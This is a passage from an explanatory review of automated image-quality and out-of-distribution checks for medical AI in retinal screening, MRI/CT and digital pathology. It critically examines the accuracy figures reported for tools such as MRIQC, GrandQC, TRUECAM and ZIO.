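A positive result could mean signs of disease, an image that the software could not assess, or a technical failure. The study does not separate these, so the figures do not measure the quality gates alone. NEC flagged 84% of the ungradable visits, but also 61% of the visits in which graders found no retinopathy (last column), so much of its apparent success comes from flagging most patients. The gap between these two rates was largest for EyeArt. MONA rarely flagged visits without retinopathy, but it also gave a negative result to nearly two thirds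 of the ungradable visits.

Rudnicka and colleagues propose that human graders should look only at visits with a positive result. Under that plan, with MONA, graders would have skipped about 3,590 of the 5,622 ungradable visits, compared with about 230 with EyeArt.

Adding a simple eye test to the software would catch most ungradable visits. The study also calculated results for a rule that sends a visit to a human grader if the software is positive or if the patient's vision is 6/12 or worse, meaning that the patient must stand at 6 metres to read what a person with normal vision reads at 12. By the same subtraction, the share of ungradable visits flagged rises from 36% to about 80% with MONA, and to between 84% and 98% with the other seven products. This makes sense because a cataract that spoils the photograph often impairs the patient's vision too. However, with MONA, the rule also raises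 the share of visits without referable disease that go to a grader from 13.5% to 26.0%.

### How leaving out ungradable eyes improves the reported accuracy

Many studies calculate accuracy only for patients who received a result, which leaves out patients with disease whose photographs failed. The number left out can be large. In the Karlsburg data, 313 of the 1,716 patients that Poschkamp and colleagues studied had moderate or severe retinopathy, according to an ophthalmologist who examined them with their pupils dilated. IDx-DR gave a result for 183 of these 313 patients and detected the disease in 165. The other 130 had no result because staff could not take all the photographs or the software rejected them.

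Three different sensitivities follow from these counts:

- among patients with a result: 165 of 183, or 90.2%
- among all patients, counting a missing result as a miss: 165 of 313, or 52.7%
- among all patients, if the clinic refers everyone without a result: 295 of 313, or 94.2%

Which figure is fair depends on what the clinic does after rejecting a photograph. The second is fair if the clinic sends those patients home without a follow-up. The third is fair if it refers them all, but the clinic then has to refer 900 of the 1,716 patients, 571 of them only because they had no result. The third figure also assumes that every referred patient attends the appointment. In the Indian study, Duggal and colleagues found that only 9 of 64 referred patients followed the advice.

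How a study counts patients without a result can also change which product looks better. Among the patients for whom each product gave a result, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 90.2% and RetCAD 70.4%. But RetCAD gave a result for 473 more patients, including many with poor photographs. When missing results are counted as misses, RetCAD had the higher sensitivity among all 1,716 patients, at 60.1% against 52.7%. A developer could therefore raise a product's published sensitivity by making its quality gate stricter, without detecting disease in any more patients. To prevent this, a study should report how many patients had no result and how many of those had the disease.

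### Whether ungradable eyes have more disease

If retinopathy is more common among patients without a result, leaving them out also makes the disease look rarer than it is, and sending them home is more dangerous. In Karlsburg, 130 of the 571 patients without an IDx-DR result (23%) had moderate or severe retinopathy, compared with 183 of the 1,145 with a result (16%). A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand such studies.

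Hunfeld and colleagues found a similar pattern in the smaller Karlsburg study. Staff could not obtain a full set of photographs from 37% of patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, compared with 10.5% of all patients. The figure was 32% for severe retinopathy in the right eye, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Age probably explains part of the link. Patients with an IDx-DR result were 46 years old on average, those with rejected photographs 61, and those without photographs 64. Older patients tend to have smaller pupils and more cataracts, and have often had diabetes longer, giving retinopathy more time to develop. Poor photographs and retinopathy can therefore occur in the same people even if neither causes the other.

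It is less clear whether the same holds in ordinary screening. The Karlsburg patients were in hospital for their diabetes and had lived with it for an average of 17 years. In the Danish general practices, 4 of the 62 ungradable photographs came from eyes with retinopathy (6%), as did 15 of the other 274 (5%), but these numbers are too small to rule out a real difference. The English study is large enough, but it does not report what later examinations found in the patients whose photographs were ungradable.

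## Detecting motion, metal and acquisition artifacts in MRI and CT

Staff can retake a retinal photograph in seconds, but a single MRI series of the brain takes about five minutes, and a patient who moved during the first attempt may well move again. MRI and CT also go wrong in ways that photographs do not. A computer reconstructs the image from indirect measurements, so a brief movement or one small piece of metal can spoil the whole image.

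### How the artifacts arise

An MRI scanner measures spatial frequencies rather than pixels. Each measurement gives the strength of one striped pattern in the image, coarse or fine, and the position of its stripes, known as its phase. The scanner collects these measurements line by line in a grid called k-space, and a Fourier transform turns the full grid into a picture. If the head moves by d millimetres, each pattern keeps its strength but changes its phase:

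value after the movement = value before × exp(−2πi × k × d)

Here k is the number of stripes per millimetre in the direction of the movement. A 2 mm movement shifts a pattern that repeats every 4 mm by half a cycle, so its light stripes land where the dark ones should be, but it shifts a pattern that repeats every 100 mm by only 2% of a cycle. Lines recorded before and after the movement are therefore inconsistent, and fine detail is degraded most, which looks like blur.

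An MRI scanner records each line of data quickly but takes minutes to step from the first line to the last, in the phase-encoding direction. Regular movements such as breathing therefore produce ghosts, or faint displaced copies of the anatomy, along that direction. Irregular movements produce diffuse noise, according to *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of AI-driven MRI Motion Artifact Detection and Correction* (2025). *AI in motion* reports that motion affects up to a third of clinical MRI sequences and that about a fifth of MRI studies need a repeat scan because of it.

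Metal distorts the magnetic field that an MRI scanner uses to locate signals, so the area around an implant can turn black or shift. In CT, metal causes measurement errors along the X-ray paths that cross it, and reconstruction turns these errors into streaks and dark bands. *SCMA* (2026), which presents a method for removing these artifacts, lists three causes: the metal absorbs lower-energy X-rays first, leaving a more penetrating beam than the reconstruction accounts for; very few X-rays get through; and some X-rays scatter and reach the detector from the wrong direction.

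A low X-ray dose makes a CT image grainy, because random noise grows as the number of X-rays falls. Halving the dose raises the noise by about 40%. Truncation means that part of the body lies outside the scanned area. The organ of interest may be cut off, and in CT the missing tissue can also leave a bright rim at the edge of the image. Wrong contrast timing is harder to spot because the image is still sharp and clean. If the scan starts too early or too late after the injection, the vessels or the tumour will not have brightened as they did in the model's training scans. Measures of noise and blur will not flag such a scan, so the contrast-phase classifiers described earlier are needed to detect it.

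### Quality measures computed from the scan

The oldest family of detectors takes in a scan and computes a set of hand-designed measurements. MRIQC, a free program for brain MRI that Esteban, Birman and colleagues (2017), in *MRIQC*, introduced, first separates the head from the surrounding air and divides the brain into grey matter, white matter and fluid. It then computes 64 numbers. Two of the simplest kinds are:

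- signal-to-noise ratio: average brightness of a tissue ÷ spread of the values in the air
- foreground-background energy ratio: average signal energy inside the head ÷ average signal energy in the air

Both measurements use the air because it should give no signal, so any signal there is noise or a ghost. Other measurements capture blur, uneven brightness and poor separation between grey and white matter.

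Esteban and colleagues trained a set of decision trees to turn these numbers into a decision to accept or reject a scan. They used 1,102 scans from 17 sites that two experts had rated, then tested the trees on 265 scans from a separate project. Accuracy was 76%, but accepting every scan would have given 72%. The trees caught only 21 of the 75 scans (28%) that the expert had rejected. Many of the test scans had a ghosting artifact that was absent from the training data, and excluding those scans raised the share caught to 46%.

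A larger comparison found similar problems. Bhalerao, Gillis and colleagues (2025), in *Automated quality control of T1-weighted brain MRI scans for clinical research datasets*, ran MRIQC and another program, CAT12, on 2,438 scans of mostly older people from 11 sites. MRIQC rejected 8.2% of the scans and people had rejected 7.1%, but they often disagreed about which ones. Cohen's kappa was 0.30, which implies that MRIQC rejected fewer than two in five of the scans that people had rejected. For CAT12, kappa was 0.28.

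Bhalerao and colleagues then trained a new classifier on the measurements from both programs. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on good scans and the accuracy on bad ones, for which guessing gives 50%. The new classifier reached 87.7% on held-out scans from the same sites. On sites absent from its training data it averaged 78.2%, compared with 67.5% for MRIQC and 60% for CAT12. The 87.7% figure is somewhat optimistic, because only 33 of the 483 test scans were bad and the team chose how many measurements to use based on performance on those same scans.

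Much simpler measurements may do nearly as well for motion alone. In *Interpretable Motion Artificat Detection in structural Brain MRI*, Nithianandam, Kaur and Sao (2026) used a histogram of how sharply brightness changes from point to point, and reached 94% accuracy on familiar sites and 89% on unseen ones.

These tools have another weakness in hospitals. MRIQC has to segment the tissues before it can measure them, and this step tends to fail on poor scans. Loizillon, Bottani and colleagues (2024), in *Automated MRI Quality Assessment of Brain T1-weighted MRI in Clinical Data Warehouses*, ran a standard segmentation program on routine scans from the Paris public hospitals. The program failed on 12 of 50 scans with severely poor contrast and 7 of 16 with severe noise.

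### Classifiers trained on rated scans

A neural network can learn to assess a whole scan directly from human ratings, without first segmenting the tissues. Loizillon and colleagues used 5,500 brain scans from 39 hospitals. Two raters excluded 1,455 of them, mostly because they were truncated or already processed, and graded the rest for motion, noise and contrast. A network trained only on these ratings distinguished bad scans from acceptable ones with a balanced accuracy of 83.6%.

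We can't expect such a network to agree with people more than people agree with one another, and people often disagree about motion. In *Motion artifacts and image quality in stroke MRI* (Krag, Müller and colleagues, 2025), pairs of junior radiologists looked for motion in the scans of 775 patients with suspected stroke. The five readers each marked motion in between 11% and 25% of the scans they saw, and kappa was 0.36. Esteban and colleagues' two experts agreed about as much, with a kappa of 0.39 for overall quality.

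Many of the apparent errors in automatic quality control occur on borderline scans. *Automatic quality control in multi-centric fetal brain MRI super-resolution reconstruction* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.89 on a hospital and a reconstruction method left out of training. Of the detector's apparent errors, 44% were close to the cut-off, where it is often unclear whether the detector or the human rating was wrong.

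### Training on simulated motion

Simulation offers developers as many labelled examples as they want, without raters. A common recipe works like this:

1. Take a scan with no visible motion and choose a few head positions.
2. Make a copy of the image for each position, rotated and shifted accordingly.
3. Compute the frequency data of each copy.
4. Assemble one new k-space grid, taking some lines from each copy.
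5. Transform the grid back into an image, which now has ghosts and blur.

A developer who simulates motion knows exactly how much was added, but simulation methods differ. Loizillon and colleagues used four head positions, with rotations of 2° to 4° for moderate motion and 5° to 8° for severe motion. *Res-MoCoDiff*, a method for removing motion artifacts, alters 7, 10 or 15 places in k-space for minor, moderate and high motion. "Moderate" motion may therefore look quite different from one paper to another.

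Loizillon and colleagues trained networks on simulated faults, then trained them further on 3,660 real rated scans and tested them on 385 others. The table gives the networks' balanced accuracy. The second column is their accuracy on simulated faults, before they were trained on real ones.

| Fault | Simulated faults | Real faults, trained on real scans only | Real faults, trained on simulated then real scans | Human raters |
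|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe motion | 100% | 73.8% | 82.5% | 86.2% |
| Moderate motion | 99.5% | 58.3% | 64.4% | 73.2% |
| Severe poor contrast | 97.6% | 84.9% | 90.6% | 87.9% |
| Moderate poor contrast | 90.2% | 67.9% | 74.1% | 84.9% |

Training on simulated data improved results by 6 to 9 percentage points. But a near-perfect score on simulated motion was almost no guide to performance on real motion, and at 64.4% the detector of moderate motion was not much better than guessing. Even the human figures are inflated, since they compare each rater with a consensus that the rater helped form.

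The drop from simulated to real scans was largest for motion, plausibly because Loizillon and colleagues could not calibrate the simulated motion against real scans. They tuned the simulated contrast until a measurement of it matched real scans, but they found no measurement of motion that tracked the raters' grades.

This also weakens the evidence in *Automated detection of motion artifacts in brain MR images using deep learning* (2024). The paper's detector had a precision of 85% and a sensitivity of 80% on simulated motion. On real scans, its output correlated strongly (−0.84) with average edge strength, a measure of sharpness. Edge strength is one of the measures that did not track the Paris raters' grades, because it also depends on contrast.

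Simulation alone can work if the training images vary enough in other ways. Bricout, Ebrahimi Kahou and Bouix (2026), in *Estimation of head motion in structural MRI and its impact*, trained a network to estimate motion in millimetres, using about 300 simulated versions of each of about 450 clean scans. The measure combines shifts and rotations, counting a 2 mm shift as 2 mm and a 2° turn about the centre of the head as about 1.8 mm.

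Bricout and colleagues tested the network on MR-ART, a set of scans from 148 adults who lay still for one scan and nodded on cue during two others. Two neuroradiologists had rated each scan as good, medium or bad. The network trained on plain simulated scans explained 94% of the variation in simulated motion, but its rank correlation with the radiologists' ratings was only 0.11. When the researchers added random noise and blur to the training images, the correlation rose to 0.66. Adding random contrast changes as well raised it to 0.71 but slightly reduced performance on simulated motion. The first network had probably learned the appearance of its training scans as well as the motion. A developer who chose between the versions by their scores on simulated scans would have missed the one that agreed best with the radiologists.

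### A detector trained on normal scans for radiotherapy

Training a detector on simulated motion does not prepare it to detect a metal hip implant. *Deep learning-based self-supervised detection and localization of magnetic resonance imaging anomalies* (Kadhim, Rogowski and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen without a check for such implants. Some hospitals plan radiotherapy from MRI alone, using software that predicts the CT image needed to calculate the dose. The MRI scan of a patient with a hip implant had a large black area around the metal, which clinically approved software filled with soft tissue, leaving out the bone. The manufacturer does not intend the product for patients with hip implants, but the software still produced an image.

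Kadhim and colleagues built a detector that learns only from normal scans. They trained it on 384 pelvic scans of men with prostate cancer, all from one scanner. One network compresses each slice into a grid of codes, called tokens, and can rebuild the slice from them. A second network learns to predict hidden tokens from their neighbours. For a new scan, the detector computes two things:

- It hides some tokens, lets the second network fill them in, rebuilds the slice and measures how much the result differs from the original.
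- It computes how surprising each real token is, as −log of the probability that the second network gave it. A token with a probability of 50% scores 0.7, and one with 1% scores 4.6.

It then counts the pixels in 12 central slices that exceed a threshold on either measure. A map of these pixels shows staff where the problem is.

The tests used 242 scans with simulated noise, motion, ghosting, blur or k-space spikes (isolated false values in the frequency data), and 36 scans with real anomalies, including 14 with a cropped field of view, 8 with hip implants and 4 with an applicator for internal radiotherapy. AUROC was 0.97 for the simulated faults and 0.95 for the real ones. At a 5% false alarm rate, the reported sensitivity was about 91% for both. A separate version for brain scans, tested mostly on lesions and signs of surgery, had a lower AUROC of 0.81.

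The figure of 91% for real anomalies needs caution because it conflicts with another result. The detector missed all five patients with a hydrogel spacer, a gel that doctors inject to push the rectum away from the prostate, and five misses among 36 scans would limit the sensitivity to 86%. The detector may have missed the spacers because its training scans contained them too. Kadhim and colleagues describe a random split of the patients and mention removing spacer cases only from the test group.

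The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because the test had only about 50 normal scans and 5% of those is two or three. Many of the real anomalies, including the cropped scans and half the hip implants, came from scans with different settings, so the detector may have reacted partly to those, although its maps did highlight the implants and applicators.

### Whether a poor score predicts a wrong answer

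Kadhim and colleagues did not test whether flagged scans led to more errors in the software that used them, which hospitals need to know. Krag and colleagues tested this for a commercial tool for detecting stroke, bleeding and tumours on brain MRI. The study's two readers both saw motion in 57 of the 775 scans.

| Finding | Tool's accuracy without motion | Tool's accuracy with motion |
|---|---|---|
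| Bleeding | 88.2% | 66.7% |
| Stroke from a blocked vessel | 88.6% | 84.2% |
| Tumour | 87.3% | 84.2% |

Only the drop for bleeding was statistically significant, and nearly all of it came from false alarms. The same artifact can therefore affect one of a tool's answers much more than another. Of the tool's 104 errors about bleeding, 85 were on scans without motion. A perfect motion detector would have removed the other 19 errors, but it would also have withheld 38 correct answers.

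Withholding answers would affect older and sicker patients more. Patients who moved were 78 years old on average, compared with 67 for the others, and were more than twice as likely to have weakness in a limb. By Krag and colleagues' counts, 40% of those who moved had a stroke from a blocked vessel, compared with 27% of the rest. Patients with ungradable retinal photographs are also more likely to be ill.

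Slight motion can also bias measurements, especially of small structures. In Bricout and colleagues' simulated scans, each millimetre of motion made the cortex, the brain's outer layer, appear about 0.15 mm thinner, or roughly 5%. They cite an earlier study of 2,141 people that found such biases even in scans that reviewers had judged free of artifacts. Children and people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) tend to move more, so researchers could mistake the effect of their movement for a thinner cortex. Rejecting every scan with slight motion would leave too few, and Bricout and colleagues suggest including the motion estimate in the statistical analysis instead. This clearly improved the analysis in 9 of 15 datasets.

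There is less evidence for CT, but it also suggests the effect depends on the task. In *Characterizing the Radiation Dose to Measurement Accuracy Relationship across Multiple Metrics* (2026), organ-outlining software mostly worked on simulated low-dose chest scans, but at the lowest doses it failed to outline the spongy bone, which spoiled the bone measurement. A general quality score can't reflect these differences between tasks. *RIQE* (2026), a recent score for CT, does not detect motion or streaks directly, and its developers claim no link with diagnostic performance.

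Scores tied to the task look more promising. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) describes earlier work by Shaw and colleagues, whose network outlines brain tissue and estimates how much artifacts add to its uncertainty. On poor-quality scans, that estimate had a rank correlation of −0.745 with human ratings of the outlines. Kadhim and colleagues cite a similar result for prostate MRI, where a score computed with a cancer-detection network was higher on scans where cancer detection worked less well.

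## Quality control of whole-slide pathology images

A fault in a pathology slide often affects only a small part of a very large image, so software can exclude the damaged part and analyse the rest. It must then determine whether enough good tissue remains, and whether the slide shows a disease the model was trained to recognise.

### From tissue to tiles

Laboratory staff fix a tissue sample in formaldehyde, embed it in wax, cut a slice about three thousandths of a millimetre thick, stain it and cover it with thin glass. The usual stain, haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), colours cell nuclei blue-purple and most other material pink. A scanner then photographs the slide at high magnification to produce a whole-slide image, which can have billions of pixels according to *Open-source framework for detecting bias and overfitting for large pathology images*. This is far more than a network can process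 at once, so software cuts the image into square tiles, often 256 or 512 pixels wide, analyses each tile and combines the results into one answer for the slide.

Each of these steps can introduce a fault. *GrandQC* (Weng, Seper and colleagues, 2024) traces folds to cutting the tissue, air bubbles to mounting the cover glass, and dark spots to dust or fingerprints. Pathologists also mark slides with pens. Poor focus arises in the scanner, but an overly thick slice can contribute. Stain strength varies between and within laboratories.

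### Finding the tissue and the artifacts

A quality-control program first separates tissue from empty glass. The simplest programs use a brightness or colour threshold, which can discard pale tissue such as fat or the thin walls of the lung's air sacs. Parreño Centeno, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology*, describe an artifact detector that raised false alarms on normal tissue, partly because thresholding had removed fat and lung tissue from its training data.

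The program then checks the tissue for artifacts. HistoQC, a free program released in 2019, does this without a neural network. *SliDL* describes it as a set of classical image-analysis modules from which users build a pipeline. Users have to adapt the pipeline to their slides. For *Impact of Tissue Thickness on Computational Quantification of Features*, for example, researchers switched off the modules for pen marks and cracks. HistoQC also computed 90 measurements per slide and compared each slide's colours with those of reference images, which can reveal a batch with unusual staining.

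Weng and colleagues built GrandQC by training a neural network to label every pixel, using 420 slides on which analysts had outlined seven kinds of artifact by hand. The developers added artificially blurred areas because the edges of real blur are hard to outline. On an ordinary computer with a good graphics card, GrandQC finds the tissue in under a second and the artifacts in under a minute. It does not assess differences in staining, for which Weng and colleagues recommend HistoQC.

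To test GrandQC, a technician at an Austrian hospital deliberately spoiled slides by pulling tissue into folds, trapping air under the cover glass and leaving fingerprints. The test used 318 slides. Weng and colleagues report Dice scores, which measure how well two outlines match:

Dice = 2 × area of overlap ÷ (first area + second area)

GrandQC scored 0.92 to 0.94 for tissue without artifacts. The GrandQC paper compares this with HistoQC's score of 0.54 in an earlier study of 49 slides, but that score was for artifacts. Clean tissue is much easier to score well on because there is usually more of it. If 90% of the tissue on a slide were clean, a program that never found any artifact would score 2 × 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 1) = 0.95 for clean tissue. Such a program would have scored lower on the Austrian slides, which had more artifacts, but 0.92 to 0.94 is still little evidence of how well GrandQC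 detects any one artifact. GrandQC also outperformed HistoQC and two other tools when all four ran on the Austrian slides, which is better evidence than the comparison with 0.54.

GrandQC labelled about a quarter of the area of dark spots and foreign objects as air bubbles or slide edges, which is harmless if the system masks every artifact. GrandQC also sometimes mistook the dark pigment of melanoma for air bubbles, a more serious error because masking would then hide the tumour. Retraining with melanoma slides reduced this problem, but it persisted in heavily pigmented eye tumours. Weng and colleagues advise users to ignore the air-bubble label in such cases.

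### Results on slides from other laboratories

GrandQC did much worse in an independent test. In *The APL Doesn't Fall Far From The Tree*, Agasi, Gourley and colleagues (2026) ran it on 15 ovarian cancer slides from Edinburgh and 10 from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public American collection. Its AUROC for separating artifact tiles from clean ones was 0.66 to 0.67 on the Edinburgh slides and 0.73 on the TCGA slides.

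Agasi and colleagues compared it with two tools that use a foundation model, a large network that has learned general features from many slides. The first, from *HistoART* (2025), learns from labelled artifact tiles and reached an AUROC of 0.91 and 0.92. The second, their own APL, needs no labels. It picks out the most unusual tiles in a laboratory's slides, groups similar ones and flags any tile that resembles these groups more than it resembles ordinary tissue. APL reached 0.90 in Edinburgh and 0.84 on TCGA, but only 0.75 when the groups came from Edinburgh and the test slides from TCGA.

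The table shows the Edinburgh results for each artifact. AUPRC is the area under a curve of precision against sensitivity. A perfect detector has an AUPRC of 1, and one that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the share of tiles with the artifact.

| Artifact | Guessing | GrandQC | HistoART | APL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Dark spots | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
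| Pen marks | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Folds | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Blood | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

GrandQC did poorly partly because Agasi and colleagues counted blood and mostly empty tiles as artifacts, and GrandQC has no label for blood. That can't explain its result for blur, which it often marked too widely. With so few slides, one or two unusual ones could also change the figures considerably. The other tools also raised false alarms, HistoART on fat and APL on dead tissue, which can be part of a tumour.

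High accuracy on one laboratory's slides is weak evidence that a quality control model will work on slides from other laboratories. *Deep Learning-Assisted Quality Control of Histology Teaching Slides* reports 99% accuracy for detecting folds, but all the slides came from one centre.

### Masking, rescanning or rejecting

Once the system has mapped the artifacts, it can mask the affected tiles and analyse the rest, or return the slide to the laboratory. Rescanning may fix poor focus, but it won't remove an air bubble or a fold. SlideInspect, a tool that Parreño Centeno and colleagues describe, gives each slide a traffic-light rating and recommends leaving the slide as it is, rescanning it, replacing the cover glass or cutting a new slice of tissue.

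Rejecting every slide on which artifacts cover too much of the tissue can lead to many needless rescans. In *GrandQC adaptation as an artificial intelligence tool for quantitative artifact detection*, Borrecho, Nina and colleagues (2026) ran GrandQC on all 544 biopsy slides that a Portuguese laboratory had scanned in one day. Artifacts covered 1.5% of the tissue on the median slide and more than 10% on 67 slides, which they classed as severe. A rule that rejected slides above 10% would have sent all 67 back for rescanning, but only one of the 544 slides had needed a new scan, after the scanner had joined parts of the image incorrectly.

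GrandQC also reported pen marks on 454 of the slides, although none had any. The false marks seem to have come from burnt tissue edges and the ink used to mark the margins of surgical samples. Most were tiny, but on 58 slides they covered at least 1% of the tissue. The analysis took a median of 24 seconds per slide. The whole batch took 8 hours and 39 minutes on one powerful laptop, compared with 7 hours and 10 minutes for the scanning, so a busy laboratory would need more than one such computer.

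### How artifacts change a model's answers

For *Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology*, Schömig-Markiefka, Pryalukhin and colleagues (2021) added artificial faults to tiles from prostate slides. They used six sets of 120,000 tiles, all of which a cancer-detection model had classified correctly, so the model's F1 started at its maximum of 1.0.

| Change to the tile | F1 afterwards |
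|---|---|
| Flipped | above 0.98 |
| Rotated | above 0.976 |
| Greasy fingerprint | below 0.98 |
| Tissue stretched or squeezed | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| Thread across the tissue, with local blur | as low as 0.92 |

Flipping a tile does not damage it, so the small loss in performance from flipping shows how unstable the model was on borderline tiles. Fingerprints caused only slightly more loss than flipping, whereas threads caused substantial loss. Blur was also dangerous, and even the two mildest levels, which pathologists would still tolerate, made the model miss 0.7% and 5% of the tumour tiles. These are errors on single tiles, so the model would still detect a tumour that fills hundreds of tiles if it missed 5% of them, but it might miss a tiny tumour in a biopsy.

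That model is old, but newer ones have similar weaknesses. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (2026) describes pathology foundation models as still fragile under realistic changes such as different staining, blur and image compression. Artifacts can also mislead a model during training. In the training slides for *Foundation artificial intelligence models enable high-accuracy diagnostic differentiation of hybrid neurofibroma/schwannoma*, pen marks remained on slides of one tumour type and jagged image edges were more common on slides of another, so a model could learn to recognise these instead of the tumours.

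Masking artifacts works well against false alarms. Weng and colleagues ran two cancer-detection models on regions of benign tissue that contained artifacts. The artifacts caused false tumour detections in 7 of 33 bowel regions and 18 of 105 lung regions. After GrandQC masked the artifacts, none of these false detections remained. Masking also improved results on tumour regions with artificial blur, although GrandQC had been trained on blur made in much the same way.

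Masking an artifact does not recover the tissue it hides. If a fold covers the only tumour on a slide, the remaining tissue will look healthy and the model will miss the cancer. Weng and colleagues therefore suggest that the system alert a pathologist when it masks a large area.

The benefit of strict filtering is less clear during model training. Parreño Centeno and colleagues trained lung cancer classifiers with and without tiles that contained artifacts. Strict exclusion removed about 43% of the available tiles, yet results differed little when both training sets were the same size. In a separate test on lymph node slides, they limited the number of tiles a model could use per slide. Choosing tiles that avoided empty background, rather than choosing at random, raised the AUROC for finding cancer from 0.758 to 0.839 because more of the tiles contained tissue.

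### Clean slides with no cancer

A sharp, well-stained slide of the wrong tissue will pass a quality check. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a realistic case of this in *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*. Their system, TRUECAM, adds safeguards to models that distinguish two common lung cancers, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. Such a model will output one of the two even if the slide shows no cancer. They used 218 slides of normal tissue from beside lung tumours as out-of-distribution inputs, taken from TCGA, which also supplied the training slides. These slides are harder to detect than slides of another organ, because cancer slides also contain normal lung tissue.

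Normal tissue on cancer slides also causes problems in training. Zhang and colleagues had a diagnosis for each slide but not for each tile, so a tile of healthy lung from an adenocarcinoma slide was labeled "adenocarcinoma". To find such tiles, they sorted all the training tiles into three groups by their features. Two of the groups each came mostly from one cancer. The third, which held two thirds of the tiles, was a mixture, so they discarded it and retrained the model. A pathologist judged that discarded tiles on two example slides showed inflamed lung, connective tissue or dead tissue, none of which helps to tell the two cancers apart.

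For a new slide, TRUECAM drops the tiles that fall into the mixed group, and the model gives each remaining tile a probability for each cancer. The best-performing score averages the higher of the two probabilities:

OOD score = 1 − (sum of each tile's highest probability ÷ number of tiles)

If three tiles have highest probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the average is 0.8 and the score is 0.2. A slide gets a higher score when the model is unsure about most of its tiles.

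This score reached an AUROC of 0.960, compared with 0.910 for a score based on the network's separate estimate of its own uncertainty. At the threshold that caught 98% of the normal slides, however, the detector also flagged 13.1% of the cancer slides. Missed normal slides would also undermine conformal prediction, which TRUECAM uses to control its error rate.

Which score worked better depended on the model. Zhang and colleagues obtained the results above with Inception-v3, a fairly old network that they trained from scratch. With two foundation models, the uncertainty score did better, reaching 0.983 with UNI and 0.993 with CONCH, compared with 0.967 and 0.854 for the averaged probability. A hospital that changes its model would therefore have to test the detector again.

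### Why an average can hide a small region

Averaging over tiles works when the whole slide is unsuitable, but it can hide a small area of an unknown disease. Suppose a slide has 1,000 tiles. The model's highest probability is 0.95 on 980 of them and 0.55 on the other 20, which show a tumour absent from the training data. The average is 0.942, so the OOD score, which is one minus the average, is 0.058. Without the tumour it would be 0.050. Ordinary slides probably differ from one another by more than that, so no useful threshold would separate slides with the tumour from slides without it.

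Scoring a slide by its few most unusual tiles would reveal the tumour, but it would also cause many false alarms. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of normal tiles will flag about 10 on a normal slide of 1,000 tiles. Folds and dust would add more, which is a good reason to mask artifacts first. A system could instead look for groups of neighbouring flagged tiles, or show the pathologist where the flagged tiles are.

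### A detector that needs no training

Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, used a foundation model that had learned from both slides and written descriptions. It can turn a slide or a phrase into a list of numbers, and a slide of a disease gets numbers similar to those of the disease's name. Their detector, ZIO, works in four steps:

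1. For each known disease, it averages the numbers for phrases such as "the pathology image shows lung adenocarcinoma".
2. It computes the numbers for one example slide of the disease.
3. It combines the two with equal weight into a prototype.
4. It measures how similar a new slide is to each prototype, and flags the slide if even the highest similarity is below a threshold.

The tests used over 14,700 slides from five collections. The main test treated the two common lung cancers as the known diseases. The table gives results for a foundation model that summarises the whole slide at once. The last column shows how many OOD slides would pass at a threshold that lets through 95% of the familiar slides.

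| OOD slides | Kahya and colleagues' category | AUROC | OOD slides that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides with a different kind of stain | Very far | above 0.99 | 0.1% |
| Brain cancer (glioblastoma) | Far | 0.99 | 5% |
| Cancer of the womb lining | Far | 0.94 | 38% |
| Colon cancer | Near | 0.99 | 6% |
| Pancreatic cancer | Near | 0.97 | 19% |
| Breast cancer | Near | 0.95 | 25% |

The cancers in the table all come from the same collection as the lung slides. Endometrial cancer was harder to detect than colon cancer, although it counts as "far" and colon cancer as "near". Despite an AUROC of 0.95, a quarter of the breast cancers would receive a lung cancer diagnosis.

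Rare lung cancers were harder still. ZIO's AUROC on them was 0.87, compared with 0.80 for the best of the five other methods in that test. On lung tissue without cancer, ZIO's AUROC was above 0.97. In both cases the OOD and familiar slides came from different collections, so ZIO may have detected differences in preparation as well as disease. Each test also took its familiar slides from a single collection, so the results do not show how often ZIO would flag ordinary lung cancers from a new laboratory.

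ZIO outperformed 40 other detectors on average, but the comparison may favour it. Most of the other detectors were designed for networks that process images, so Kahya and colleagues ran them all using a network of this kind, but trained it on the foundation model's lists of numbers rather than images.

A second version of ZIO works on tiles. For each known disease, it uses only the 10 tiles that most resemble that disease, because averaging over the whole slide would hide a small tumour among healthy tissue. This helps when a slide contains a small amount of a known cancer, but not when a known cancer lies beside a small area of an unknown one. Ten tiles of the known cancer are enough for the slide to pass, regardless of the other tiles.

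The tile version was also usually weaker on cancers of other organs. For the colon cancers in the table, its AUROC was 0.81, and 80% of them would pass. Kahya and colleagues found a similar gap when they used seven types of rare brain tumour as the known diseases and 118 other types as OOD. The AUROC was 0.93 for whole slides but 0.75 for tiles, possibly because a single tile shows too little of the surrounding tissue to tell similar tumours apart.

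## Uncertainty scores taken from the model's own output

Zhang and colleagues' lung cancer detector flags a slide when the classifier's highest probabilities are low. Many other detectors also use the classifier's own output, and most need no change to the trained model. All of them rely on the assumption that a classifier is less confident on unfamiliar images.

### Scores from a single prediction

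The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability the model assigns to the class it predicts. A detector flags an image when this probability is below a threshold.

Entropy uses the probabilities of all the classes:

entropy = −(sum of p × log p over all classes)

Entropy is zero when one class has a probability of 100%, and highest when all classes are equally likely. With two classes, it ranks images in the same order as the maximum softmax probability, but with three or more the rankings can differ. For example, probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% have the same maximum as 50%, 25% and 25%, but the second set has higher entropy (1.04 against 0.69) because all three diagnoses remain possible.

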